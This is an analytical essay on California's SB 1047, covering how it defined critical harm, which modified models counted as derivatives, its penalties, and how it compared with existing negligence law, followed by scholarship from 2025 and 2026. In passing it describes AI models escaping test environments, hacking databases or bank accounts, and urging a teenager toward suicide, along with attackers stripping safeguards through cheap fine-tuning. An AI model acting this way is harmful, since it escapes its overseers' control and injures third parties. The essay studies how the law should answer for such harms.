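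Another critic proposed excluding anything a human expert could provide, at least for cyberattacks, because human experts already write computer viruses. The critic feared that the bill would otherwise effectively ban any jailbreakable model that was good at programming. This fear was exaggerated, since reasonable care takes a model's benefits into account. The change would also have removed much of the cyberattack category, which was aimed at models that give expert skills to people who lack them.

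### "Materially enabled"

In August, the Assembly inserted "materially" before "enabled" in the definition of critical harm, but the bill did not define the phrase. Its supporters offered several readings of it:

- Mowshowitz took it to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome", and thought courts would probably have required this anyway.
- The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges often to ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", so that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it.
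- leogao, who had consulted a law professor, thought that a model that halved the cost of making a bioweapon probably would not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. A model that made it a hundred times cheaper probably would.

These readings are stricter than the ordinary sense of the words. Most people would say that someone who pays half the cost of a bomb has materially helped the bomber, even if the bomber could have found that money elsewhere. A pure but-for test also has an awkward result when two companies sell equally capable models, because each could say that the attacker could have used the other's. The exclusion for public information suggests that the Legislature did not intend this, since the exclusion disregarded what people could learn from other covered models.

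Two more exclusions limited the developer's responsibility. One excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that harm. For example, if a criminal gang used a chatbot only to translate the menus of an attack program it already had, the damage would not count as critical harm.

The other exclusion removed harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The list included "storage" because a thief might steal a model that its developer had never released. Calvin described the case the exclusion was meant for, in which a criminal turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The definition did not require carelessness, although Mowshowitz wrote that harms counted only if the developer's failure to take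 reasonable care had caused or enabled them. A harm could be "critical" even if the developer had met its duty of care.

### Did liability begin at $500 million?

Many summaries gave the impression that a company faced no liability until its model caused a catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz wrote in his short summary that the Attorney General could fine a developer if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harms. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

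The penalty clause, section 22606(a)(1), applied to a violation that led to someone's death or injury, to theft or to "harm to property", or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It did not mention critical harm, so a single death or a damaged building was enough. Under a separate provision, the Attorney General could also seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) before any harm had happened. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* and Calvin correctly described the clause as limiting fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

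A reader who noticed the difference asked about it in an online forum soon after the bill passed. Another participant, who had read the bill several times, replied that the Attorney General could sue in two situations, when a model had caused more than $500 million of harm and when a company had broken a procedural rule, for example by faking its safety tests. The first reader answered that one of the bill's rules was to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and that a company could break it even if no critical harm followed. For example, if a self-driving car killed one person and its maker's safety protocol was much worse than other companies', the maker might be fined. The reader was unsure whether the bill covered self-driving cars and acknowledged that courts might reject the argument, perhaps because a company might be found to have failed to take care to prevent a harm only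 if that harm occurred.

Under the bill, failing to take reasonable care was a violation in itself, and whether that violation had caused any of the listed harms was a separate question. Ordinary negligence cases, by contrast, require damages. A driver who speeds past a school has failed to take reasonable care to avoid hitting a child, even if every child is indoors, but nobody could sue that driver for negligence because there would be no damages.

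The self-driving car is a poor example for a different reason. The clause required that the *violation* cause the death, and carelessness about bioweapons in a protocol would not cause a car to hit a pedestrian. Courts in negligence cases generally hold defendants responsible only for the kinds of harm whose risk made their conduct careless, and they might have read "causes" in the same way. A small cyberattack would have been a much better example because it is the same kind of harm as a large one.

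To see how much the two readings differ, suppose a lab estimates a 1% chance each year that someone will use its model to attack a water utility. Nine out of ten such attacks would do about $50 million of damage, and the tenth would spread to other utilities and do $1 billion. Checking customers' identities would prevent all of these attacks and would cost $800,000 a year. Even if the lab counts only the critical harms, the checks are worth

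1% × 10% × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

This is more than the checks cost, so a lab that skips them has failed to take reasonable care to prevent a critical harm. One of the smaller attacks then occurs, destroying $50 million of pumps and hurting nobody.

If liability began at $500 million, the lab would owe no penalty, and nine out of ten attacks that followed from its carelessness would cost it nothing under the bill. Under the actual clause, the Attorney General could seek damages and a penalty of up to a tenth of the model's computing cost for a first violation, because the violation caused harm to property. If the attack had only shut the utility down, costing local businesses $50 million in lost sales, the result would be less certain, because lost sales may not be "harm to property".

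The $500 million figure still limited what developers had to guard against. If no attack using the model could have caused mass casualties or more than $50 million in damage, the bill would not have required the lab to check its customers, and the lab would not have faced a penalty for the destroyed pumps.

The definition of critical harm also affected how much care the bill required. If the checks cost $1.2 million, a lab counting only critical harms could reasonably skip them, because the expected loss from those harms was $1 million a year. The smaller attacks add 1% × 90% × $50 million = $450,000 a year, bringing the total to $1.45 million, which is more than the checks cost. The lab could therefore have complied with the bill's duty of care and still been careless under ordinary negligence law, where every foreseeable injury counts.

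### Who answered for modified copies

The definition of critical harm covered harms from a "covered model derivative" as well as from the original model. Developers had to take care about both, so the definition of a derivative determined which modifications by other people this duty covered. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as connecting the model to new tools.

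Under the July text, a copy of a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations became a new covered model, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024). Whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer.

In August, Wiener added a $10 million spending threshold to protect people who fine-tune open models. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would not count as a developer and would have no obligations under the bill. Mowshowitz, like many others, summarized this as leaving the original developer responsible for models fine-tuned for less than that amount.

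The enrolled definition does not fit this summary, because it included only copies fine-tuned with *no more than* 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more than* $10 million. Davis Wright Tremaine repeated this wording without comment in *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024). Gibson Dunn told clients in *Regulating the Future* (2024) that derivatives included copies "whether or not they have been modified". Covington wrote in *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) that fine-tuned derivatives needed *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, but that was the test for a new covered model.

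| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Under the literal text | Under the common summary |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer | Same |
| Up to 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | Derivative; the original developer must take care about it | Same |
| Up to 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative | Original developer |
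| More than 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither | Original developer |

The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if it passed both the computation and cost tests, so a derivative should have been any fine-tuned model that failed either one. The drafters seem to have copied the cost condition from one definition into the other without reversing it.

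Read literally, the rule would also have applied only for a short time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25, so only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would be derivatives. That range shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and it disappears once 10^26 operations cost about $33 million, because 3 × 10^25 operations then cost $10 million. Mowshowitz presumed this would happen by January 2027, although the state could have raised the limit on operations from then on.

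A court would have had good reasons to reject the literal reading. That reading would make the original developer responsible for a stranger who spent $15 million modifying a copy of the model but not for one who spent a few dollars removing its safeguards, a result nobody had argued for. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which required protocols to describe how the developer tested for risks from "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size. But courts are cautious about adding to a statute that imposes penalties, and a developer could have argued that it was entitled to rely on the words the Legislature passed.

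Even on the literal reading, a developer could not safely have ignored cheap fine-tuning. A copy "combined with other software" counted as a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning cost, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model usually runs it inside other software. The Attorney General could also have argued that the original model, which was certainly covered, had materially enabled whatever the altered copy did. That argument would be strong if the attacker had spent $200 removing the safeguards from a model that could already attack a power grid, but much weaker if the attacker had spent $9 million training the model to do it.

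## The final text compared with existing California law, provision by provision

Newsom vetoed the enrolled bill, so no court interpreted it. Any comparison with existing law rests on the bill's wording and on how California courts have interpreted similar statutes. Supporters said the bill mostly put existing duties in writing, while opponents said it would make developers pay for harm caused by other people.

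### Two accounts of the same text

Soon after the August amendments, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a phone call with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. As Marcus paraphrased him, Ramakrishnan thought the bill's liability rules mostly clarified what was probably already true but not yet widely known. He considered this useful because tort law cannot deter people who "don’t know the law exists and applies to them".

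The sponsors took the same position in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) agreed that the standard was not completely new but added that the bill would have broadened the state's authority.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill's main addition to current law was transparency, since developers would have to publish their safety plans and hire outside auditors. If a catastrophe occurred, he expected the lawsuit to differ from an ordinary one mainly in that the court would have the company's plan and risk assessment, and the Attorney General could bring the case.

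He also turned the supporters' claim against the bill's critics. If the bill only repeated existing law, it could not threaten anyone's business: "Either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal." This argument assumes that existing law already gave a clear answer, and it leaves out enforcement. Suppose a careless lab's model helps someone do $50 million of damage to a utility. The utility has a 40% chance of winning a negligence suit, because it may be unable to prove which model the attacker used or to persuade a judge that the lab owed it a duty. The lab's expected cost is $20 million. If the bill raised the chance of losing to 70% and added a $20 million penalty, the expected cost would be

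70% × ($50 million + $20 million) = $49 million.

The lab's duty would be the same, but breaking it would cost more than twice as much.

Opponents described a much larger change. CalChamber wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2025 policy statement, that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". It compared developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around their engine, and were "automatically liable" if somebody did. This describes strict liability, which the enrolled bill did not impose.

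Ball objected to the August text on different grounds. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that broad liability waivers had been key to the success of open-source software, and called the bill "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy".

Law firms described the bill to clients in more neutral terms. WilmerHale's *California Greenlights Two Significant AI Bills* (2024) presented it as imposing a duty of reasonable care, like a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury (2024) wrote that it "would place liability on the developers of AI models". Both descriptions suggest that the bill would add something new to the law, although a legislature can also impose a duty that already exists.

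### The provisions sorted

Two existing powers come closest to those the bill would have given the Attorney General. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and some local prosecutors sue over any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A court can order the business to stop the practice and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Public officials can also sue to end a public nuisance, meaning a condition that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community.

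In the table, "restated" means a court would probably have reached the same result without the bill, "clarified" means the bill made an uncertain rule more definite, and "new" means existing law had no close equivalent.

| Enrolled provision | Closest existing rule or power | Restated, clarified or new |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care in the developer's own conduct | Civil Code section 1714 | Restated |
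| Reasonable care about misuse and modified copies | Section 1714, with its limits on duties to control other people | Clarified, and new wherever a court would have found no duty |
| No release at unreasonable risk, 22603(c) | Negligence suits after harm; nuisance | New |
| Injunctions before harm | Unfair-competition and nuisance suits | Mostly new |
| Attorney General's suit for damages | Victims' own negligence suits | New plaintiff; mostly old liability |
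| Punitive damages | Civil Code section 3294 | Restated, for a new plaintiff |
| Penalties of up to 10% and then 30% of computing cost | Unfair-competition penalties | New |
| Published protocols and audits, incident reports | Laws on privacy policies and data breaches | New |
| Void liability waivers, 22606(c)(1) | Civil Code section 1668 | Mostly restated; new on shifting liability to users |
| Disregard of corporate form, 22606(c)(2) | "Alter ego" doctrine | Clarified and somewhat extended |
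| Other law preserved, 22606(e) and 22608 | Courts' usual reluctance to displace common law | Mostly restated |

### The duty of care when someone else does the harm

Three months before his call with Marcus, Ramakrishnan had co-written a longer account of existing law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three hypothetical disasters. In one, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from their test environment and damages machines around the world. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built otherwise.

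They thought the developer might plausibly be liable in all three cases, but wrote that it was unclear when courts would hold a developer liable for carelessly enabling a criminal. Some judges might let a jury decide whether the safeguards were good enough, while others might shield developers, as some have shielded gun makers. Ramakrishnan's phrase "mostly clarifies" therefore covers both telling developers about a duty they clearly had, as with the escaped worm, and answering a question that California courts could have decided either way, as with the criminal's worm.

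Few people disputed that there was a duty of care in the case of the escaped worm. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball himself later wrote that everyone owes society such a duty.

The case of the criminal's worm is harder, because *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* limits the duty to protect people from harm done by others. A developer would argue that it had sold a useful general tool to the public and had no control over the criminal. It could also cite the California Supreme Court's decision in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which generally protects manufacturers from liability for harm done by other companies' products. If the judge agreed, the case would end before a jury considered how good the safeguards were.

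CalChamber's engine analogy describes this existing rule much better than it describes the bill. A company that makes a sound engine and doesn't help design the car is usually not liable for the car. SB 1047 required more of AI developers, who had to take reasonable care that neither their models nor certain modified copies would "materially enable" a critical harm. Mowshowitz believed that developers already had to care about modified copies and that the bill only made this unambiguous. He may have been right, but *O'Neil* would have given a developer a serious argument against that view. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also treats the duty to prevent downstream misuse as a difference between SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

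In a suit by the Attorney General, a judge would not have had to weigh the *Rowland* factors to decide whether the developer owed a duty, because the bill itself required developers to guard against harm that others might cause. The parties would still have argued about whether the developer had been careless and whether its carelessness had caused the harm.

A victim suing on her own could not have relied on the bill so directly, because it gave her no right to sue. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) points out, however, that a statute can create a duty for negligence law, and California courts have used statutes this way. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), a tavern owner kept serving a customer who then drove down a mountain road and hit another car. Under the older rule, the tavern was not liable, because the drinking rather than the serving counted as the cause of the accident.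 The California Supreme Court abandoned that rule, relying on a statute that made it a crime to serve an obviously drunk customer. The statute gave injured drivers no right to sue, but it helped the court decide that the tavern owed them a duty. The Legislature abolished most of this liability in 1978.

A victim's lawyer could have used SB 1047 the way the injured driver used the liquor law. The developer would have answered that the Legislature chose to let only the Attorney General enforce the bill, and that its savings clauses preserved existing rights without adding any. California courts have also often held that a statute can show how much care a defendant owed only if the defendant already owed a duty of care. The bill would still have strengthened the victim's case, because a judge could hardly have called it bad policy to require care that the Legislature had just required.

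### Stopping a release before anyone is hurt

Section 22603(c) banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the ban could apply even if the developer's own tests had missed the risk. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, summarized the ban more narrowly, as applying if such risks "are found". The ban also covered a company's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A lab could therefore have violated it by using a dangerous model to run its own payment systems, even if it never released the model.

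Negligence law discourages careless releases, but developers owe damages only if someone gets hurt. Under the bill, a careless release would have been unlawful from the first day, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it.

Others shared Brookings's view that the August amendments had removed this power. Marcus wrote that the bill could now "basically" be used only after something really bad had happened, and quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz, who took the same view. Gibson Dunn told clients that a lawsuit required harm or imminent risk. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) correctly applied that condition only to the penalties and listed injunctions separately.

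The amendments nearly reversed the June arrangement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June text allowed damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but allowed penalties without either.

Existing law gave the Attorney General a less certain way to stop the release of a risky model than SB 1047 would have. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the release was unlawful or unfair when no statute prohibited it.

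A nuisance suit would have been even harder. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for interiors while knowing it was poisonous. The state would struggle to show anything similar about a developer that forbids misuse and tries to block it. A suit to stop a release would also have to prove a nuisance before the harm existed, whereas the paint had been on the walls for more than sixty years.

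Mowshowitz thought that even under the bill, getting an injunction before harm occurred would be "a high bar to clear". California law would have made it somewhat easier. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that when a law expressly lets the government seek an injunction, and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the harm to each side. A lab fighting an order to withdraw a $200 million model could probably show such harm. The Attorney General would also have had to show a probable violation, which could be difficult when experts disagreed about the risk.

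### Damages and penalties

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages" as well as penalties. Under existing law, injured people can sue for their own losses, and the state can sue for damage to its own property. The bill would have given the state's lawyers advantages over victims suing alone. They could have demanded a company's unredacted protocol and audit reports before filing a case, and a company that lost would have had to pay the state's legal fees, whereas each side usually pays its own in an ordinary negligence case.

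The bill did not specify who would receive the damages. The June version had provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text omitted those words. The sponsors still expected the money to redress harm caused by violations. If victims had also sued, a court would have had to ensure that the developer did not pay twice for the same loss.

The enrolled text also did not limit damages to physical harm, which could have been one of the bill's largest additions to existing law. Suppose an attacker uses a model to destroy $20 million of equipment at a power company, and the blackout costs local businesses $600 million in sales. Under the *Southern California Gas* decision, the businesses could not recover their lost sales in a negligence suit. Ramakrishnan later urged courts to extend the duty of care to some economic injuries caused by AI models. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General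 could have argued that "monetary damages" already included them. The developer would have answered that the Legislature did not mean to abolish the existing limit by using a familiar legal term. The text does not clearly resolve the question.

Punitive damages would have changed less. The bill allowed them under the existing statute, Civil Code section 3294, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Conscious disregard for other people's safety can meet that standard, though ordinary carelessness does not. Marcus hoped the bill would prevent "Ford Pinto-like situations", in which a company knows of a danger and fails to act. An appeals court had already applied California negligence law to the Pinto in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), upholding $3.5 million in punitive damages. The court cited evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that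 the fuel tank was vulnerable and knew of inexpensive ways to protect it.

The bill would have made such knowledge easier to prove. To win punitive damages from a corporation in California, a plaintiff must generally show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. SB 1047 would have required developers to make senior personnel responsible for the protocol and to have the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign an annual statement assessing the remaining risk. After a disaster, that statement would have made it hard for the officer to claim that nobody in management knew about the danger.

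The bill kept its original penalty rates, 10% for a first violation and 30% for each later one. The final text applied them to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices, so the maximum penalties for a $200 million training run were $20 million and $60 million. The June text had based the penalty on everything spent to develop the model except labor. If the same lab had also spent $60 million on data, its maximum penalties under the June text would have been $26 million and $78 million. The market-price rule could have raised the penalty for a company that owned its data centers and trained its models for less than the market rate.

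The size of these penalties matters most when nobody has suffered a large loss. The next table is based on three assumptions: the lab with the $200 million model has carelessly violated the bill for the first time, a court finds that it owed the victims a duty, and all the damage is to property.

| What follows from the violation | Victims' negligence suits | Attorney General's suit under the bill |
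|---|---|---|
| No harm and no imminent threat | Nothing | An injunction, but no penalty |
| An imminent threat that the lab stops in time | Nothing | An injunction and a penalty of up to $20 million |
| $50 million of damage | $50 million | The same damages and a penalty of up to $20 million |
| $1 billion of damage | $1 billion | The same damages and a penalty of up to $20 million |

The penalty adds at most 2% to what the lab would already owe for a $1 billion disaster, but it is the only money the lab would have to pay for a near miss.

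The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 is far smaller than the bill's penalties, but it applies to each violation, and courts can count violations by the message or by the customer. A false safety claim sent to 8,000 customers could cost a developer $20 million under existing law. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising. SB 1047 prohibited false statements about a safety protocol only when they already violated other state law, so its new penalties would have mattered more for a developer that was careless but honest.

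### Published plans as evidence

Before SB 1047, a developer could train a frontier model without writing a safety plan, and a developer with a plan could keep it secret. The closest state rules concern privacy. Websites that collect Californians' personal information must post a privacy policy and follow it, and companies must report certain data breaches to the people affected. The bill would have applied similar requirements to catastrophic risks, but not all the documents would have been public:

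| Document | Public | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Redacted copy | Full copy on request |
| Annual audit report | Redacted copy | Full copy on request |
| Annual statement of compliance | No duty to publish | Sent to the Attorney General |
| Report of a safety incident | No duty to publish | Sent within 72 hours |

Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The bill exempted the protocols and audit reports from requests under the state's public-records law. It did not exempt the annual statements and incident reports, so a journalist or victim could have requested them, although more general exemptions might have applied.

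These documents could have helped victims even though the bill gave them no new right to sue. Suppose a lab promises in its published protocol to test each new version of a model for the ability to attack industrial machinery. The next audit report shows that the lab released a version without running the test. Someone then uses that version to wreck a factory.

The factory's owner could read both documents before suing. Without them, she might have to sue on little more than suspicion and survive the lab's motion to dismiss before she could demand its internal records, if it had kept any. The protocol would help her show that the lab foresaw this kind of attack, which van der Merwe and colleagues considered important when a criminal has misused a product. She could also use it to suggest what a careful developer does, because California juries may consider a defendant's own safety rules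 as evidence of reasonable care. The audit report would show that the lab had broken its promise, although she might need to call the auditor as a witness. If competitors' protocols required the same test, she could use them to show the jury that the precaution was practical.

She would also have to prove that the lab's model was involved in the attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that victims of AI-assisted crimes may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. A provision that received little attention required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that their models' actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be traced to those models. This might have helped victims more than the published plans, because a victim can use evidence of a developer's carelessness only if she knows whose model was involved.

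Van der Merwe and colleagues also identified that, under negligence law, a company may avoid investigating a danger because a plaintiff could later use its findings against it. SB 1047 would have removed that choice by requiring developers to test for critical harms, record the results, and keep the records for five years after a model became unavailable.

Some of the bill's specific duties could also have supported the presumption of negligence in section 669 of the Evidence Code. For example, developers had to be able to shut down the models they controlled. If a lab lacked this ability and its model kept attacking a hospital's computers for nine hours after the staff noticed, the hospital could have argued that the violation had prolonged the damage. It would not have had to show separately that a careful developer makes sure it can shut down its models. A victim could rarely have used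 a failure to publish a protocol in this way, because that failure would not usually have caused the attack.

A reader of Zvi's guide on LessWrong asked whether a developer could be sued for having no protocol, and whether the bill guaranteed any transparency. The Attorney General could have sought an order requiring the developer to write and publish one, but the bill itself set no fine for the earlier failure to do so unless harm or an imminent threat had followed. Gibson Dunn also thought that the requirement to assess risks might violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Federal appeals judges had recently ruled against parts of two other California laws on that ground.

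### Open-source licenses and liability waivers

Section 22606(c)(1) voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill. It also voided terms that shifted this liability to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products.

Ball was right that open-source software depends heavily on waivers. A typical license provides the code "as is" and disclaims liability. But the license protects the developer only against people who accept it. If a criminal downloads an open model and uses it to attack a hospital that has never used the model, the hospital has waived nothing and can sue the developer for breaching whatever duty negligence law recognizes. The license also could not have stopped the Attorney General from suing.

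The bill also left most of each waiver in force. If a startup used bad code from an open model and the code deleted its customer database, the startup would usually remain bound by the waiver in the license, because nothing in SB 1047 required developers to prevent ordinary bugs. The clause affected a waiver only when the liability came from a violation of the bill, as it might if a power company used a model that then attacked the company's own network. A court would probably have refused to enforce the waiver in that case even without this clause, because Civil Code section 1668 already invalidates contracts that excuse a party from its own "violation of law, whether willful or negligent".

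The ban on shifting liability went further. Companies often require customers to cover legal claims arising from the customers' conduct. For example, Meta's license for its Llama 3 models requires users to protect Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using such terms to make users pay for a developer's own violation. The rule would have applied to both free open models and paid services. Developers selling access to large companies might have lost more, because those customers could have afforded to pay.

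Open developers had more reason to worry about the duty of care than about their waivers, because a court might find that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless. Brookings observed that the duty mattered only to the extent that tort law did not already require the same care. If Mowshowitz was right about existing law, open developers were already taking this legal risk, and the bill would have made it harder to ignore. If a court would have found no existing duty to guard against misuse, the bill would have removed that protection, but only for developers of covered models.

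### Companies set up to avoid paying

The bill also tried to prevent developers from isolating their liabilities in a company with no money. The enrolled text required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if this threatened to frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. The affiliates would then be jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the full amount from any of them. National Law Review summarized the provision less strictly, as letting courts disregard corporate formalities.

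California courts could already ignore the separation between companies under the "alter ego" doctrine. A plaintiff has to show that the companies are not really separate and that treating them as separate would be unjust. Judges look at whether the companies mix their money, share offices and employees, or leave one company with too little capital. A plaintiff's inability to collect is not enough to meet this test.

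A wealthy parent company might put its $200 million model in a subsidiary that has its own offices, accounts and directors but only $5 million in the bank and no insurance. Under the alter ego doctrine, the subsidiary's well-kept records would help the parent, although its lack of capital would count against it. Under SB 1047, the records would have mattered much less if the evidence showed that the parent had created the subsidiary to avoid paying for disasters. The provision still allowed companies to use subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons, and its phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by law" allowed a court to apply existing limits.

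### What the savings clauses preserved

Section 22606(e) of SB 1047 provided that the enforcement section did not limit other laws. Mowshowitz summarized this as "the people you harm still get to sue you". Section 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with existing ones and preserved existing rights and remedies.

Victims would probably have kept their claims even without these clauses, because courts are reluctant to assume that a statute replaces the common law. But a developer could have argued that the duty to prevent misuse was new and that only the Attorney General could enforce it. When a California statute creates a new right and a detailed way to enforce it, courts sometimes treat that remedy as the only one available. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990) that this rule does not normally apply to rights that already existed at common law. Section 22608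 would have made the developer's argument much weaker against a victim who sued for ordinary negligence.

The clauses also kept the ordinary rule that compliance is not a safe harbor, so a developer that passed every audit could still lose a negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought legislatures should be cautious about changing that rule, because a company that is immune when it meets a fixed standard has less reason to exceed it.

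Gibson Dunn and WilmerHale wrote that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill. This is accurate for the bill's own penalties and damages, although employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation. It is less certain for injunctions, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a private Unfair Competition Law claim based on a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that statute.

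The Attorney General or a local prosecutor could have used the Unfair Competition Law against a developer that never published its protocol, seeking up to $2,500 per violation even before any harm occurred. A private plaintiff who had lost money or property because of a violation could also have sued, but only for an injunction and the return of that money or property, not for damages. The penalty for a single missing protocol might have been very small, but it could have been much larger if a court counted each day or each customer as a separate violation.

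## 2025 and 2026: scholarship, lawsuits and later statutes on the same question

After the veto, frontier developers in California remained subject to ordinary negligence law. Supporters had claimed that SB 1047 mostly restated existing duties. If they were right, victims should be able to hold a careless developer liable without the bill. By late 2026, the case for such liability was strongest where a company's own model caused the harm and weakest where a criminal used the model against strangers.

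### What negligence covers without a new statute

Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor who had told Gary Marcus in 2024 that the bill mostly clarified existing law, made the argument at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. Products liability might also apply, but no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

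He prefers negligence partly because it covers more of what a developer does. Products liability generally concerns things that a company sells or distributes. It may not cover a lab that uses a dangerous model internally or lets a thief steal the weights, and it may not cover many open releases. Anyone who carelessly creates a risk of physical injury can be negligent, whether or not they sold anything.

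In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. The incident closely resembled a scenario that Ramakrishnan and his co-authors had imagined two years earlier, in which a computer worm escaped from a lab's tests. A product liability claim would be awkward because OpenAI had not sold the model to the company the model attacked. A negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care in running the tests, though the victim might still have to show more than financial loss.

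Ramakrishnan is much less certain about misuse by other people. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Andrew Ng, that liability should attach only to specific applications, never to the underlying model. He calls the idea that developers owe nothing for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he says it is unclear how much liability they should face when they foreseeably enable misuse. Courts have often protected ordinary commerce by finding no duty. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check whether a customer has a driver's license, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

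He is similarly cautious about modified models. Suppose a developer gives a university a copy of its model, and the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. The modified model misdiagnoses a patient, who dies. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to suspect the university would be careless. This example doesn't settle the dispute about open models, because a company that publishes its weights knows that some strangers will remove the safeguards.

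### Two gaps that Ramakrishnan would fill

Ramakrishnan thinks existing negligence law is inadequate. A careless developer might release an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that has sexualized conversations with a child and causes severe distress. In both cases the developer may owe nothing, because negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The victim cannot sue the AI either, a gap he calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

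Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing from criminal law and from torts such as fraud and battery. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be unlawful if a person did them. SB 1047 made a similar comparison in its definition of autonomous conduct, but only for catastrophes, while Ramakrishnan would apply it to the fraud against a single customer.

His rule would also have one of the bill's difficulties. A human salesperson commits fraud only by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, so a court would have to decide what counts as an AI agent's knowledge. Under Ramakrishnan's alternative, the court would instead ask whether the model's behavior violated clear expectations of safety.

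He also wants to make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, the family would ordinarily need evidence about how the company trained and tested the chatbot. Ramakrishnan expects that the family would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but the cost may deter them from suing or force them to accept a smaller settlement. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", jurors could infer carelessness from the transcript alone, though they would not have to. A stricter version would require the company to prove that it had been careful.

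This doctrine would help victims most when a model plainly misbehaves, and much less when a criminal hides his purpose. The phishing email that Dean Ball had GPT-4 write in 2024 shows no malfunction, because an honest IT director could have asked for the same message. The victim of such an email would still need evidence that a careful developer would have detected the attacker or blocked the request.

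### Strict liability and unpaid benefits

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that developers cannot charge for all the good their models do. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for every such theft would discourage it from offering good programming lessons to anyone.

Gabriel Weil, who had criticized SB 1047 for being too lenient, would keep strict liability and use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to block a particular useful answer.

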